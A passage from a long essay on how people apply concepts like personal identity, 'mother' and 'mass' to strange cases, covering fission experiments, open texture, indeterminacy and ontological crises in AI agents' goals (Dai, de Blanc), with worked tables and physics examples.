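| He fetches clothes and stays for a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% |
| The two travellers' weights change over a week | 100 | 77% | 88% |
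| A short version with exact times | 100 | 70% | 79% |

In the first, second and last experiments, about half of the participants read a control story with only one Derek. The percentages for those experiments are from the other half.

Many people are willing to say that Derek is in two places at once, but it is less clear what they mean by it. In the first experiment, 70% said that Derek hugged both women, but only 56% of the same people then ticked both Venus and Mars. In the last experiment's control story, where a maid fetches the trousers from Mars, 19% still placed Derek on both planets. Some people evidently read the stories or the questions carelessly.

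The higher figures for location may have another cause. In the last four stories, both travellers go back through the machine and one man steps out on Earth, holding what each had fetched. The question also changed from where Derek was at the end to where he had been at any point. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose thought experiments inspired these stories, imagined dividing his mind during a maths exam to work on a problem in two ways, then reuniting it. He thought the quick reunion was one reason we would say there was only one person. Readers might think the same about a traveller who comes home as one man. Because the ending and the question changed together, we can't tell how much each mattered.

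### Who gets the money?

People might think harder about who is who when asked to divide money. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, told 1,525 Americans to imagine that an accident in hyperspace would replace them with two people. The participant's body, personality, memories, friends and possessions each went to one of these two successors. A randomly chosen stranger of the same age and gender supplied whatever a successor was missing. The experiment used all 2⁵ = 32 ways to distribute the five features.

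This experiment closely resembles the dog puzzle in the last section, but with five features instead of three. If people had picked a rule at random, the group should have shown no clear preference.

In the first study, 704 people divided $100,000 in compensation between the two successors. The most common choice was an equal split, but on average people gave more to the successor with their personality and to the one with their memories. The other three features made no reliable difference. In the second study, 821 people chose one successor to receive an inheritance that could not be divided. Having the memories multiplied a successor's odds of being chosen by about 9.5, and having the personality by 3.7. The body (1.6) and friends (1.4) mattered less, and possessions had no reliable effect.

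People largely agree on what matters most, even in cases none of them has encountered, though some participants also thought the body or friends were important. When memories and personality went to different successors, people in the second study found it harder to choose an heir. In the first study, more than half of the participants given this case divided the money roughly equally.

Money is an imperfect measure of identity. When asked for their reasons, 87 people in the first study said, in effect, that they were making up for losses, and others mentioned fairness. Making the inheritance indivisible rules out an equal split, but not every other motive. Someone could choose the heir who remembers the dead relative without believing that she is that heir.

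Woike and colleagues therefore also asked people directly whether they agreed that they would be two people after the accident. On average, people disagreed, but a sizeable minority agreed. De Freitas and Rips cite the study as one in which people split into two copies and most divided the money evenly, apparently in conflict with the logic of identity. But the successors weren't copies. If one has my memories and the other my personality, I might divide the money because each has half of what I care about, without thinking that I am both of them.

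### When one successor has a better claim

De Freitas and Rips suspected that people say "both" mainly when they have no reason to choose. In their first experiment, 350 people imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of them, then chose whether "you" at the end was the original, the copy, both or neither. When the original was still alive and the story didn't describe the copy's point of view, 87% chose the original and 13% chose both.

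Other versions of the story strengthened the copy's claim by having the scientists kill the original or by describing waking up in the copy's body. The description of waking up raised the share choosing the copy from 6% to 33% and the share choosing both from 13% to 25%. The experimenters take the increase in people choosing the copy as evidence that the two candidates compete for a single identity. But the description tells readers that they no longer feel they are in the original body and now feel they are in the copy's. This comes close to suggesting the answer, so the wording may explain part of the effect.

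A second experiment, with 262 people, varied how much the story revealed about the copy's experience. When it revealed more, more people chose the copy and more chose both. In a third, 176 people first read that the original had died and then that scientists had revived it. After the revival, the share choosing the copy fell from 32% to 16%. The competition theory says that identity goes to the stronger candidate, so it predicts that people who had chosen the copy would switch to the original. Of the 56 who had chosen the copy at first, 13 did, but 23 switched to "both", 19 stayed with the copy and one chose neither. This is mixed evidence for the theory, because the most common change was to "both", which violates the logic of identity.

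The fourth experiment used pure fission. Derek disappears from his house, and two identical men step out of machines at the houses of a friend and a relative. When one group was asked who Derek was, 62% said both. Another group read that the two men came home that evening, and was asked who can get into bed with Derek's wife. The experimenters expected this to make people take the implications of "both" more seriously, but 57% still gave that answer. The difference was small, though statistically significant in their analysis. The word "can" is also ambiguous, since both men are physically able to get into the bed whether or not either is her husband.

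The last experiment asked 208 people to imagine that they themselves had split in this way. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the statement that they existed at both houses at once about 71 on average. The average was 78 among those who first tried to imagine both houses simultaneously. But only 26% of them said they had imagined being two consciousnesses. The rest had imagined one consciousness that flipped between the houses, watched them side by side, or saw them superimposed.

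De Freitas and Rips conclude that people don't really represent one person as two, even when they say "both", but their experiment can't establish this. As the researchers point out, people can't picture a four-dimensional cube but can believe that one is possible. Similarly, even if people can't imagine two points of view at once, their concept of a person might still allow one person to be two.

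It is still unclear what people mean by "both". They might mean that each man would count as Derek if the other weren't there, that each is just like Derek, or that they could think of themselves as first one and then the other. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a person continues as whichever later person is their closest continuation, provided it is close enough, and that in a tie neither candidate is the original. Most participants in these fission experiments gave a different answer in a tie. Their answers don't settle whether there is a right one.

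### Does it still do its job?

People may have other ways to choose between the halves of something that splits. In *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity*, Zeng and Rips (2025) asked whether it matters which half can still do what the original was for. In one example, Sam uses a tube named Gollywag for pole jumping. One morning he finds two smaller tubes near where he left it, and only one works for pole jumping. In the first experiment, 58 students read 48 stories like this and rated how likely each part was to be the original, from 1 to 5.

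Parts that kept the function were rated about one point higher when the function depended on the material, as when a candle burns, and about 0.4 points higher when it depended on the shape, as with the tube. A second experiment with 32 students found the same pattern. The researchers suggest that function matters partly because losing one like burning makes people suspect that the material itself has changed.

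This shows that people use more than looks and continuity to keep track of objects. But the students rated each part separately, so a student who gives both parts a 4 may believe that both are the original, or only that each is a good candidate. Ratings of likelihood can't distinguish between these beliefs.

### Strangeness or splitting?

People in these experiments didn't do worst in the strangest situations, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain why they lost track of things. Infants tracked a rigid, sand-covered cone hanging from a string but lost track of sand, though the cone was hardly more familiar to them. The control story in Weaver and Turri's first experiment had the same machine as the main story but only one traveller, and 86% of readers agreed that Derek hugged his wife on Venus and someone else hugged his mother. Nobody has met a person who travelled as information through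 a wormhole, but the machine didn't confuse readers much until it produced a second Derek.

The case of the single traveller is also unfamiliar, since his memories and appearance continue in a new body on another planet. Most people still gave the same answer. Their agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can no longer apply a concept once features that usually occur together are separated, though it doesn't prove that their answer is right.

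Some failures happen in ordinary situations, such as when a cracker breaks. Rips and Hespos (2015) report that infants can anticipate up to three hidden solid objects, so they may lose track of a larger group even if every object in it is ordinary. Vision can also face the same kind of ambiguity when nothing splits. The commentary *Swapping or Dropping?* points out that when two objects pass close to each other, each object seen a moment later could be a continuation of either.

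In many of the hard cases, more than one candidate has a good claim to be the original, and nothing decides between them. People had little difficulty when a living original stood next to its copy. They had more when memories went to one candidate and personality to the other, and in pure fission most did not choose between the candidates. Sand may be difficult for a related reason, since a pile has no fixed boundary that would make one later portion the continuation of an earlier one.

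Perception often fails gradually. Infants lost track of the putty behind one screen but not behind two, and splitting weakened the adults' advantage in recognising letters. Judgments about people can change more abruptly. De Freitas and Rips describe a 2022 study by Finlay and Starmans that asked participants about a man with brain damage who receives brain tissue from a dead donor. Most participants did not agree that his identity had changed when the donor supplied 75% of his brain tissue, but most did when the donor supplied all of it.

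Averages can make sudden changes look gradual. In the hyperspace study, the average answer to the question about being two people was close to neutral, but one group strongly agreed and a larger group strongly disagreed. To find out whether a person's concept stops applying gradually or suddenly, experimenters would have to ask the same person about a series of cases that change in small steps from ordinary to strange.

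The first step of the argument therefore needs correcting. People can lose track of things in ordinary situations and can agree about some very strange ones, so familiarity is a poor guide to where they will have trouble. A better guide, at least for particular people and objects, is whether one candidate clearly has the best claim to be the original. This helps Turner and Pope, because it means people can sometimes succeed outside everyday life. The sceptic's worry remains, since a powerful agent that can copy, divide and rebuild things could produce many situations with no clear best candidate.

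## In a strange new case, is there a right answer to miss?

In the pure fission experiment, 62% of one group of readers said that both of the men who stepped out of the machines were Derek. If the question of who Derek is has a right answer, at least 38% of that group missed it. If it has none, nobody missed anything, and a reader who couldn't decide may have fully understood the story.

The argument about the familiar range depends on whether strange cases have right answers. When people hesitate or disagree about a strange case, this shows that they have lost track of the right answer only if there is one. Designers also can't fault a method for leaving a question open if nothing could settle it.

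### Waismann's giant cat

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave an influential reason to think that some of these questions have no answer. He was arguing against the theory that a statement's meaning is the method of verifying it. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, and you go and look, stroke the animal and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it a cat with extraordinary powers, or a member of a new species? Waismann thought that people had never given the word "cat" a meaning that settles whether it applies to such a creature.

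His other example was gold, which chemists could identify by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but also gives off a new kind of radiation. He accepted that this doesn't happen, but it could, and then people might have to change their definition of gold. They had defined it well enough to tell it from other metals and had never needed to go further.

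Waismann called this open texture. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) notes that his original German phrase means "the porosity of concepts". According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that nothing about the established use of P, and nothing about the non-linguistic facts, determines whether P applies to *a*. Normally, our use of the word "cat" sets the conditions for being a cat, and the facts about an animal decide whether it meets them. With the giant cat, someone could know all the facts and still have no condition to check them against.

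Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because many ordinary men are neither clearly tall nor clearly not. People can fix this when they need to, for example by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. They can't fix open texture this way, because they don't know which case will raise the next doubt. Someone could specify exactly how many hairs a bald man may have and still not know what to say about a man with two heads, only one of them hairy. *Why Open Texture?* (Imocrante and Zanetti, 2020) takes the two-headed man example from the philosopher Fenner Tanswell.

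Waismann thought that most empirical concepts are like this, because nobody can finish describing a real thing. He could describe his right hand by its size, colour, tissue and chemistry, and there would always be more to add. Imocrante and Zanetti object that this explanation may be circular, since one reason a description might stay incomplete is that its own terms have open texture. A simpler objection is that always having more details to add doesn't show that any of them would make someone doubt that the thing is a hand.

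Another weakness of the cat story is that it begins with a question about knowledge, namely whether the speaker can be certain that there is a cat next door. A creature could be a cat even if nobody who had watched it grow could be sure. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) criticises Waismann for failing to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. So his examples show that people might not know what to say, but they don't yet show that there is no right answer.

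### When one mother becomes three

A better example has already happened. For most of history, people could safely assume that the woman who produced an egg also carried the foetus and, adoption and stepmothers aside, brought up the child. Medicine now allows three different women to do these things. The philosopher Simon Blackburn used this case to explain open texture in his dictionary of philosophy, and he considered it fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother.

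More information wouldn't settle which woman is the mother. A DNA test can identify the woman who supplied the egg, but no test could show that supplying the egg matters more than the pregnancy. "Mother" wasn't a vague word before such cases arose, since people could nearly always say who a child's mother was. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when something speakers had taken for granted turns out to be false. In the terms used earlier, it appears at a case shift.

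They say a community can then simply decide whether the word applies to the new cases. The word can also acquire more than one sense, with people using whichever suits their interests. Or people can coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Someone who uses the new terms can describe the three women completely without answering the old question, which is a good reason to suspect that no fact was missing.

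### Copying people

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had a similar suspicion about personal identity. He complained that philosophers who ask what "same person" requires in unprecedented circumstances assume that words have "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains the point with John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "Same person" might mean "same body" or "same memories", and, as with the rules for "dog", everything people have said fits both. On Quine's view, nothing settles which bed the prince is in.

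Uploading, in which a computer would run a copy of someone's mind, would separate even more features that normally occur together. An uploaded person might have all of the original's memories but no living body, and there might be a thousand copies of her.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that Quine's criticism might be fair if people had no reaction to such cases, but that most people react strongly, and their beliefs are about themselves, not words. The experiments with Derek support him, since the great majority of readers gave the same answer about the single traveller. If people who have never discussed a case nearly all extend a word to it in the same way, their earlier use of the word probably rested on more than a list of examples. A defender of open texture can accept this and say that the case of the single traveller was never open, and that the cases that divide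 people are better candidates.

A strong reaction may still be mistaken. Parfit studied these reactions because he thought some of them reveal false beliefs about what people are.

Kathleen Wilkes argued in 1988 that the reactions aren't even good evidence. A thought experiment, in her view, should work like a real experiment, which changes one thing and holds the background fixed. Stories about people dividing don't fix the background. They leave out, for instance, how a university would cope if its population could double every few days, so each reader fills in the background differently. She also argued that such a story is biologically impossible in the world as we know it. Moving it to a world with different biology doesn't help, because that world differs from ours in ways nobody has specified, and we don't know what we would want to say there. She recommended studying real cases instead.

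*Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) takes a more moderate view and treats such stories as analogies that can be strong or weak. We can easily tell whether a neighbour with amnesia is the same person, but we have no hope of telling whether a Martian who splits like an amoeba is, because we know nothing about Martians. The philosopher Marya Schechtman's story about a poison falls between these cases. As the poison destroys one organ after another, doctors learn to replace each of them, until they are moving patients' cerebrums into newly grown bodies. The patients go home to their families and jobs, and everyone calls the operation a full body transplant. On this view, the story is good evidence that people would survive the operation, because so much of its world is like ours.

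The philosopher Simon Beck answered by describing a society with the opposite custom, where people treat the body left behind as the original person, now severely demented, and take out a restraining order against the woman who keeps turning up with her memories. A reader's verdict may depend partly on which society the author describes. This supports Wilkes's view that the background matters, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer. Wilkes's dilemma also applies only while the case is imaginary. If someone built a copying machine, the real world would supply the background, and people would have to decide what to say about the copies.

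### Parfit's empty questions

Parfit argued directly that some questions of identity have no answer. He began with a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the old club or a new one exactly like it? If the club's rules don't cover how to revive it, and no law settles the matter, there may be no answer, even for someone who knows everything that happened, including who met, when and under what rules. Parfit called such a question empty. People can choose to call it the same club, but they wouldn't be discovering a fact by doing so.

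He thought the same could be true of people. In his example, a surgeon has a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of Parfit's memories and traits with Napoleon's. After one or two switches, Parfit is a little more bad-tempered but clearly still alive. After all of them, nothing of his psychology is left. Somewhere in between, he thought, "Am I about to die?" could be an empty question, even for someone who knew exactly which memories would remain.

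Most people find this hard to believe about themselves. They feel that any future person must either be them or be someone else. Parfit argued that this could be true only if a person were something, such as a soul, separate from a brain, a body and a series of experiences. He thought there could have been evidence for souls, for example if a Japanese woman remembered a Bronze Age warrior's life and could tell archaeologists where he had buried his bracelet, and if there were many similar cases. There is no such evidence, and there is plenty of evidence that memory and character depend on the brain, which can be damaged by degrees.

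Even if Parfit is right, some strange cases have a right answer. On the accounts of identity he considered most seriously, one person can't continue as two, so neither man who steps out of the machines is Derek. The 62% who said "both" would then be wrong. Parfit thought this mattered less than it seems, because Derek's relation to each man contains everything worth caring about in ordinary survival.

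### Are people at least consistent?

People's judgments about identity also seem to contradict each other, which is another reason to distrust them. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams described two kinds of operation. In one, a person's psychology moves to a new body. In the other, a person's body loses its psychology and then suffers pain. He expected people to say that the person goes with the psychology in the first case and stays with the body in the second. Some earlier experiments seemed to confirm this.

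*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports two larger tests, with 733 and 1,109 participants after exclusions. In some versions of the story, doctors moved the participant's brain to a new body. In others, they wiped the participant's memories and personality to stop an infection. Each operation either succeeded or failed, and some versions added painful injections afterwards. In every version, most people said that they would survive or would feel the pain, even when the transplant destroyed all their memories, and even when no stream of consciousness connected the patient before the operation with the patient after it.

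The paper concludes that these judgments are consistent and so give no reason to suspect a cognitive bias. People may just have a minimal idea of survival. For example, they may believe in a soul that can continue without any particular memories or body.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, with some reservations. The experimenters excluded more than half of the people recruited for each test for not answering the questions or for failing a check of their understanding. The brain itself also moved in the transplant story, so someone who thinks that a person goes wherever her brain goes could say "I survive" even after a transplant that erased her memories, without believing in a soul.

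Consistency doesn't make the answers right, either. If people say "I survive" because they assume they have featureless souls, and Parfit is right that there are none, they make the same mistake every time. The paper explicitly leaves open whether there are any facts about personal identity for people to track.

### The case for hidden facts

So far, the argument for indeterminacy has relied on the assumption that if past use doesn't settle a case, little else could. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a reason to doubt this. On their view, a word such as "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the things people normally call gold, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. People intend the word to mark a real division in the world, and leave it to scientists to find out where the division lies.

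This answers Waismann well. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and they already classify its radioactive forms this way. So if each atom of his radiating substance had 79 protons, it would be gold. Someone in 1945 who couldn't decide would then have been ignorant of a fact, and someone who confidently said "not gold" would have been wrong. The carbon-14 stone is also diamond on this view, whatever its weight, because its atoms have six protons each. But that settles only what the word "diamond" applies to. A buyer who had always wanted diamonds might discover that she also cared about their weight.

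Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they doubt that it settles every case. Classifications depend on what people want them for, so cooks group tomatoes with lettuce while biologists group them with oranges. The sciences also aren't meant to cover every conceivable case. Biology deals with creatures on this planet, or at least creatures with similar histories, so it may not settle how to classify a cat that rises from the dead. Finally, speakers seem to intend "gold" to follow a natural division but not "table", and it is unclear what makes the difference.

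D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, adds that a typical example often has several natures that a word could refer to. Philosophers have proposed about twenty definitions of "manipulation", which match on ordinary cases but differ on odd ones, such as manipulation that nobody intended. Pointing at a clear case and saying "whatever that is" doesn't single out one definition, because the clear case fits nearly all of them. He found a similar split when he asked English speakers whether someone who hallucinates a tiger sees a tiger. He thinks the conventions of English leave a cloud of acceptable definitions.

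"Person" could still be a word of the first kind. Madden (2024) defends animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism, in *Personal Identity and the Self*. If this is true, a person doesn't survive being uploaded, because the computer program isn't the original organism. If so, every participant who said that Derek travelled by machine was mistaken about a biological fact. The standard objection to animalism is the brain transplant, in which most of the organism stays behind but the thoughts and memories seem to go with the brain.

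### Boundaries nobody could find

Timothy Williamson defends a more radical view, that even vague words have exact boundaries and we don't know where they are. Let C(n) be the statement that a human being who is n days old is a child. C(1) is true, and C(36,500) is false, since nobody is a child at a hundred. If every statement in between is either true or false, as ordinary logic assumes, there must be some n for which C(n) is true and C(n + 1) is false, so childhood ends on a particular day. By the same reasoning, Waismann's giant creature either is a cat or isn't, and one particular switch is the last that the surgeon can flip harmlessly.

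Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that anyone who believes this must explain why we should think such boundaries exist and why we can't find them. On the first question, Williamson can say that every rival theory must give up some part of ordinary logic. On the second, he argues that knowledge needs a margin for error. If people had used the word "child" very slightly differently, the boundary might have fallen a day earlier, so someone who named the right day would have been lucky. Ray (2004), in *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, argues that this doesn't explain our ignorance. Many people also find it incredible that the way we talk could fix an exact day.

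The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave a more practical warning that people give up on hard questions too quickly. A snake's tail starts where its ribs end, though the question of where it starts sounds unanswerable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. Detectives had no way to tell which identical twin had committed a murder until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. Each case seemed undecidable because of what people didn't yet know.

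### What this does to the objection

These views disagree about what a researcher learns when people can't settle a case.

| The case has | People who hesitate | People who agree | A method that leaves the case open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right answer | have missed nothing | share a way of extending the concept | has made no mistake |
| A hidden answer that science could find | lack a fact | may all be wrong | should go on looking |
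| A hidden answer that nobody could find | lack a fact they can't get | may be right by luck | could not reliably do better |

Suppose researchers test people on ten strange cases, and people agree on six and split evenly on the other four. If all ten cases have right answers, half of the people are wrong about each of the four, which is the kind of failure the sceptic predicted. If the four have no right answers, those failures disappear, but only six cases are left as evidence. Those six are probably the ones most like everyday life, so people would have a better record on an easier test.

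Because of this indeterminacy, the sceptic can no longer count every disagreement as a failure, and Turner and Pope can't count the indeterminate cases as successes. Human beings therefore provide less evidence about the hardest cases. But there is also less to solve, because no method could have found the intended things where nothing determines what they are.

The agent would still have to act even if there were no right answer. If a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", the captain still has to decide whether to sail. An agent with the goal of keeping people alive would have to decide whether to send them through Parfit's machine, even if "Will they survive?" were an empty question. Someone would have to choose what the goal should cover. They could choose wisely or foolishly, but they couldn't miss the right answer, because there wouldn't already be one.

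Under the Kripke–Putnam view, the human record could be much worse than it looks, because even when everyone agrees, everyone could be wrong about a thing's hidden nature. People might still succeed eventually if their concepts lead them to accept correction from those who find out more (discussed in a later section). Under Williamson's view, unclear cases have right answers, but researchers couldn't know them well enough to grade people's judgments, which for an engineer is hardly different from there being no right answers.

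None of these views has to be true of every concept. The case for hidden facts is strong for "gold" and "diamond" and weak for "mother". For "person", it depends on whether animalism or a belief in souls is correct. If neither is, Parfit's argument is the best guide we have, and at least some questions about partly altered people and imperfect copies have no answer.

A defender of human concepts could excuse any failure, though, by declaring a case unanswerable whenever people do badly on it. A fair test would be to teach people everything relevant about the case and then ask them again. If they converge, as people would about the snake once they knew about its ribs, their first disagreement probably came from ignorance. If they know who supplied the egg, who carried the foetus and who brought up the child, and still disagree about who the mother is, this is some evidence that the question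 has no right answer. It isn't proof, because people could still discover another relevant fact, as they did with the twins' fingerprints.

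## Do human concepts survive a change of scientific theory?

Teaching people everything relevant about a case often means teaching them a new theory of it. People have kept their concepts through many such changes. They still recognized chairs after physicists discovered atoms, and they still enjoyed sunrises after astronomers concluded that the Earth moves. AIXI-atomic, the diamond-seeking agent that can't represent nuclei, fails at this kind of change, so the human record looks like the evidence that Turner and Pope need. How strong that evidence is depends on how people keep their concepts when their theories change.

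### Keeping the old picture

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in 2012 that people mostly don't carry their concepts over to a new scientific theory. He imagined a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its goal is a function of these things. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The function requires a list of objects with shapes and colours, so when it receives particles instead, it returns an error and the robot crashes.

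People keep functioning when they learn physics. Dai's explanation was that they never replace their old model with the new one. They keep an everyday ontology of themselves, other people and lifeless matter, leave their values attached to it, and add some rules for consulting physics when it helps. For example, a father running a bath may know that heat is the motion of molecules, and he may use a thermometer. He wants the baby to be comfortable, but he has never had to work out which movements of particles would amount to a baby in pain. Dai thought this arrangement was clever because it lets people benefit from new physics without answering such questions. He didn't expect it to keep working in a future where minds run on strange hardware, exist in huge numbers of copies or merge into groups.

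Dai also asked whether anyone had ever come through a real crisis of this kind. He didn't think losing faith in God was a good example, because a person who stops believing in God still believes that she, other people and lifeless matter exist. A reader objected that the loss would be enormous for someone whose every duty came from God's commands. Dai doubted that anybody's values really work like that, since religious people often disobey what they believe God commands.

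If Dai is right, people may have avoided the problem without solving it. Another of his readers thought there was nothing left to solve, because a person's values were about the physical world all along. In this reader's view, the physical world causes her everyday picture of it through her senses, and that picture leads to a judgment about what is good or bad, so the two processes together lead from physical situations to judgments. This seems right about the father and the bath. But the combined process only covers situations that a person can perceive and describe, and it repeats any mistake she makes in perceiving them. For example, a convincing robot dog produces the picture of a dog, so she will treat it as one until she looks inside.

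An artificial agent could copy the human arrangement if its designers gave it an everyday layer of objects, attached its goal to that layer, and let it use physics only for predictions. That might be enough for a household robot. But an agent that plans directly in the new theory chooses among configurations of particles, and to compare two of them it has to work out which contains more dogs. People rarely have to do this, because they choose among a few actions that they already describe in everyday terms, such as running a bath or calling a vet. The agent would need a general function from particles to dogs that also works for configurations nobody has seen, and nobody has written one. Dai's arrangement is therefore a reasonable solution for agents that plan as people do, but it only postpones the problem for an agent that plans in particles.

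### Translating a goal between small worlds

Dai took the term "ontological crisis" from Peter de Blanc, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc tried to build the missing function for very simple worlds.

Each of his models has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At every step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent's sensors register something that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, holds the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has an old model, O₀, and a goal U that gives every old state a score. It now believes a new model, O₁, whose states have no scores. De Blanc's procedure supplies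 them:

1. Choose a map φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. Choose a second map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse.
2. Check the maps against the agent's predictions. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what action *x* will do, and translate the result back. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, the new model's own prediction. Do the same in reverse, and check that the two models also predict similar sensor readings.
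3. Add up all the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.
4. Give each new state the average score of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It often got stuck at different answers, so he took the best of ten runs:

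| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Averaging them down each column gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. Almost anyone would agree with this.

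The example becomes harder if the agent's goal was instead to stand in old place 3. The same map now gives scores of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent walks to new place 4. That is correct if its designers wanted it next to the right-hand end, but if they wanted it two steps from the left-hand end, it should stop at new place 3. These were the same place in the four-place corridor, so the designers may never have considered which they meant. The procedure selects one reading without flagging the ambiguity. The dog's three features raised the same difficulty, which here appears in a world with four states.

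The procedure also can't distinguish between states that lead the agent to the same predictions. Suppose two states in the old model differ only in whether a kennel holds the owner's dog or a perfect replica, and nothing the agent can do or sense reveals which. A map that swaps the two states gets the same total, so the owner's affection could end up attached to the replica. The philosopher Hartry Field discusses a similar mathematical case in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000). The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and any mathematical truth stays true if we swap them throughout. If an isolated community had invented its own names for the two roots, nothing could determine which name to translate as "*i*".

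De Blanc called his corridor method ad hoc and didn't claim that it solved the general problem. It takes too much computation for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous worlds or agents whose sensors change. It also can't yet handle his opening example, in which an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. He ended by recommending that researchers find out how people reinterpret their own values, eleven years before Turner's essay made a similar appeal.

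### What did Newton mean by "mass"?

People have sometimes struggled with changes of scientific theory. Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that special relativity left "mass", a central word in physics, without a definite reference.

Newton believed that a body's mass stays the same however fast it moves, and that its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity fits both beliefs. A body's rest mass, *m*, is the same for every observer. But its momentum is γ*mv*, where *v* is its speed, *c* is the speed of light, and

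γ = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

So momentum divided by velocity is γ*m*, which physicists call relativistic mass. At 0.6 of the speed of light, γ = 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1/0.8 = 1.25. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram then has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

There are other candidates. Newtonians also measured mass by the force needed to accelerate a body. Formulas in Rivadulla (2004), *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, imply that for a push along the direction of motion, force divided by acceleration is γ³*m*. And according to *Relativistic mass and modern physics* (2011), a heavy body that speeds past a distant particle deflects it as if its mass were γ(1 + *v*²/*c*²)*m*. Here are the results for a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, both at 0.6 of light speed and at 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the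 Sun:

| Way of measuring mass | At 0.6 of light speed | At the Earth's orbital speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rest mass | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Momentum divided by velocity | 1.25 kg | 1 kg + 5 micrograms |
| Gravitational effect on a distant particle | 1.70 kg | 1 kg + 15 micrograms |
| Force divided by acceleration, along the motion | 1.95 kg | 1 kg + 15 micrograms |

For an airliner, the first two rows differ by less than a billionth of a gram per kilogram. Nobody in Newton's time could have noticed a difference that small, so nobody had a reason to choose between the two.

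Field concluded that Newton's word for mass "partially denoted" both rest mass and relativistic mass and fully denoted neither. Newton's statements about mass are still true if they are true on both readings. For example, a resting anvil has more mass than a resting feather on either reading. But if someone had told Newton that a body moving at 0.6 of light speed had a mass of exactly 1 kilogram, and this was true on only one reading, the claim would have been neither true nor false as he used the word.

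Field's later paper describes an earlier case of this. Before Newton, people didn't distinguish weight from mass, and "heavier than" could have meant either. A 10-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a 5-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs only about a third as much. People had used the phrase almost entirely for things at the Earth's surface, where the object with more mass nearly always weighs more too, so their usage didn't settle which rock is heavier.

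The rock on the Moon is a new case, so a case shift might explain the difficulty there. It can't explain what happened to "mass", because the bodies stayed the same when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. Newton's laws were supposed to cover everything, including particles that were already moving at enormous speeds in his day. Strictly, even a kilogram of the moving Earth had no exact Newtonian mass, though only a few millionths of a gram were in doubt. A theory shift was therefore enough to make the meaning of "mass" uncertain, but the effect was large only in cases far from anything people had measured.

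Many physicists would say that the meaning of "mass" was never unsettled. In *The Concept of Mass* (1989), the physicist Lev Okun wrote that modern relativity has only one mass, which does not vary with velocity. Einstein recommended in a 1948 letter that people speak only of rest mass. Rivadulla concludes that "mass" has meant rest mass all along, and credits the philosopher John Earman with a similar reply to Field. On this view, Newton was talking about rest mass and had some false beliefs about it, including that the masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) treats that belief as an empirical mistake. Suppose two lumps, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, move in opposite directions, each at 0.6 times the speed of light. Their momenta cancel and each has 1.25 times its resting energy, so the rest mass of the pair is 2.5 kilograms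 rather than 2.

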